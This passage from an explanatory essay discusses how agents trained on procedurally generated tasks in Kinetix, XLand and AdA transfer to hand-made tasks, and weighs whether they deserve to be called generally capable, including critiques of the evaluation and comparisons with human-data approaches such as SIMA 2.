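Unlike XLand's chasm, these hand-made tasks are within the training space, since the random generator could in principle have made every one of them. In practice, it would almost never assemble a working pinball table, so the results still show that the agent learned something about mechanics from random shapes that carried over to designed machines.

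In a more direct test, Matthews and colleagues put the target out of reach at the top of the screen, so the best the agent could do was move its body directly underneath. It did this very well with a car and a body driven by thrusters, and slightly less well with a snake. With 2,000 randomly assembled bodies, its position still tended to follow the target's, but only loosely. An agent that acted at random showed no such tendency.

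As in XLand, the general agent was most useful as a starting point. The researchers fine-tuned copies of an agent trained on medium tasks, one for each large hand-made task. On average, the copies learned faster than agents trained from scratch. They became competent with difficult versions of a hopping robot and a walking robot, which the original agent could not control and new agents never mastered consistently. On one obstacle course, the copy learned more slowly than a new agent.

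In the most striking case, a car must first drive away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap, and the agent loses reward as the distance grows. Agents trained from scratch never reached the target in a billion steps. A general agent that had never seen the task succeeded about 5% of the time, and a little fine-tuning made it reliable. By the p(1−p) formula, general training had raised the learning signal from zero to about 0.05. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened on only 2 of the 74 tasks. The car result also comes from a single copy of the general agent.

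### Do such agents deserve the name?

Stooke and colleagues say that general capability is "not strictly defined". Within the XLand task space, they want an agent that fails completely on as few tasks as possible, is competent on as many as possible, and has broad ability rather than narrow skill. Their agent did well by that standard. Much of the disagreement arises because they call the agents generally capable in the paper's title without mentioning XLand.

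Enthusiasts expect varied tasks to produce generally capable agents. An online post, *notes on aloe*, argues that XLand's tasks are so varied and so densely packed that agents trained on them "have no choice but to become generally capable", and treats population-based training as a side point. On this view, an agent that meets enough different goals, worlds and opponents can't rely on tricks that suit only some of them, so a richer set of tasks should produce a more general agent.

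The results from AdA's two pools and from Procgen fit this argument. But agents needed tasks that suited their current ability as well as variety. In both versions of XLand, they did far worse without a rule for choosing among the tasks. The post's claim about population-based training is better supported, since AdA did without it.

Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner are more reserved in *Proposal*. They describe the XLand agents as behaving "somewhat competently" and suggest measuring how an agent's ability to generalise changes with the complexity of the problems. AdA's comparison between the empty room and the varied worlds is an imperfect attempt at this. Without such measurements, success in XLand gives little idea of how much more training or variety a more complicated world would require.

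One reason for caution is that new XLand games used for testing are built from the same four relations, the same shapes and colours, and the same gadgets as the training games. The network's design also suited the structure of the goals, since it estimated the value of each option in a goal separately. During training, it also had to predict whether each relation in its goal currently held, with the simulator supplying the correct answers. This makes the agent's skill at switching between options less surprising.

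Supporters can reply that every test has to share something with training, and that the simulator gave the agent no such answers at test time. The agent also handled some of the situations in the hand-made tasks that the generator never produced. This is a fair defence of the claim that the agents learned more than a list of known games. It doesn't support a claim about worlds with other relations and physics, where nobody tested them.

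A relative score also doesn't show how good an agent is in absolute terms, since 112% of a poor standard may still be poor. AdA's scores have a similar problem, because they are measured against a fine-tuned copy of AdA itself. Other measurements don't depend on rival agents. XLand's agent got at least 65% of the possible reward on the hand-made tasks, Kinetix reports how many tasks an agent solves, and AdA's raw rewards are reported alongside those of human players. These figures show that the agents are competent but uneven. They fail some tasks completely and play others almost perfectly.

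The objection that has strengthened most since 2021 is that agents can instead become general by learning from human data. Matthews and colleagues mention the view that large transformers trained on text and video will eventually become general agents. They answer that an agent trained only on a fixed dataset often can't go beyond that data, whereas one that gathers its own experience can. Yet SIMA 2, which builds on a model trained on human data, can converse and act in worlds it has never seen, and no agent trained only in XLand can do anything comparable.

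The two routes can be combined. SIMA 2 also improved through experience it had generated itself, and the language models that Zeng and colleagues trained on generated problems got better at 50 kinds of problem they had not practised. In both cases, human data supplied the general knowledge and reinforcement learning added to it, so neither result shows how capable an agent could become through generated tasks alone. AdA's century of play suggests that training from scratch is a slow way to acquire common sense. It may matter most where human data is of little help, as with Kinetix's randomly assembled machines, which no person has learned to control.
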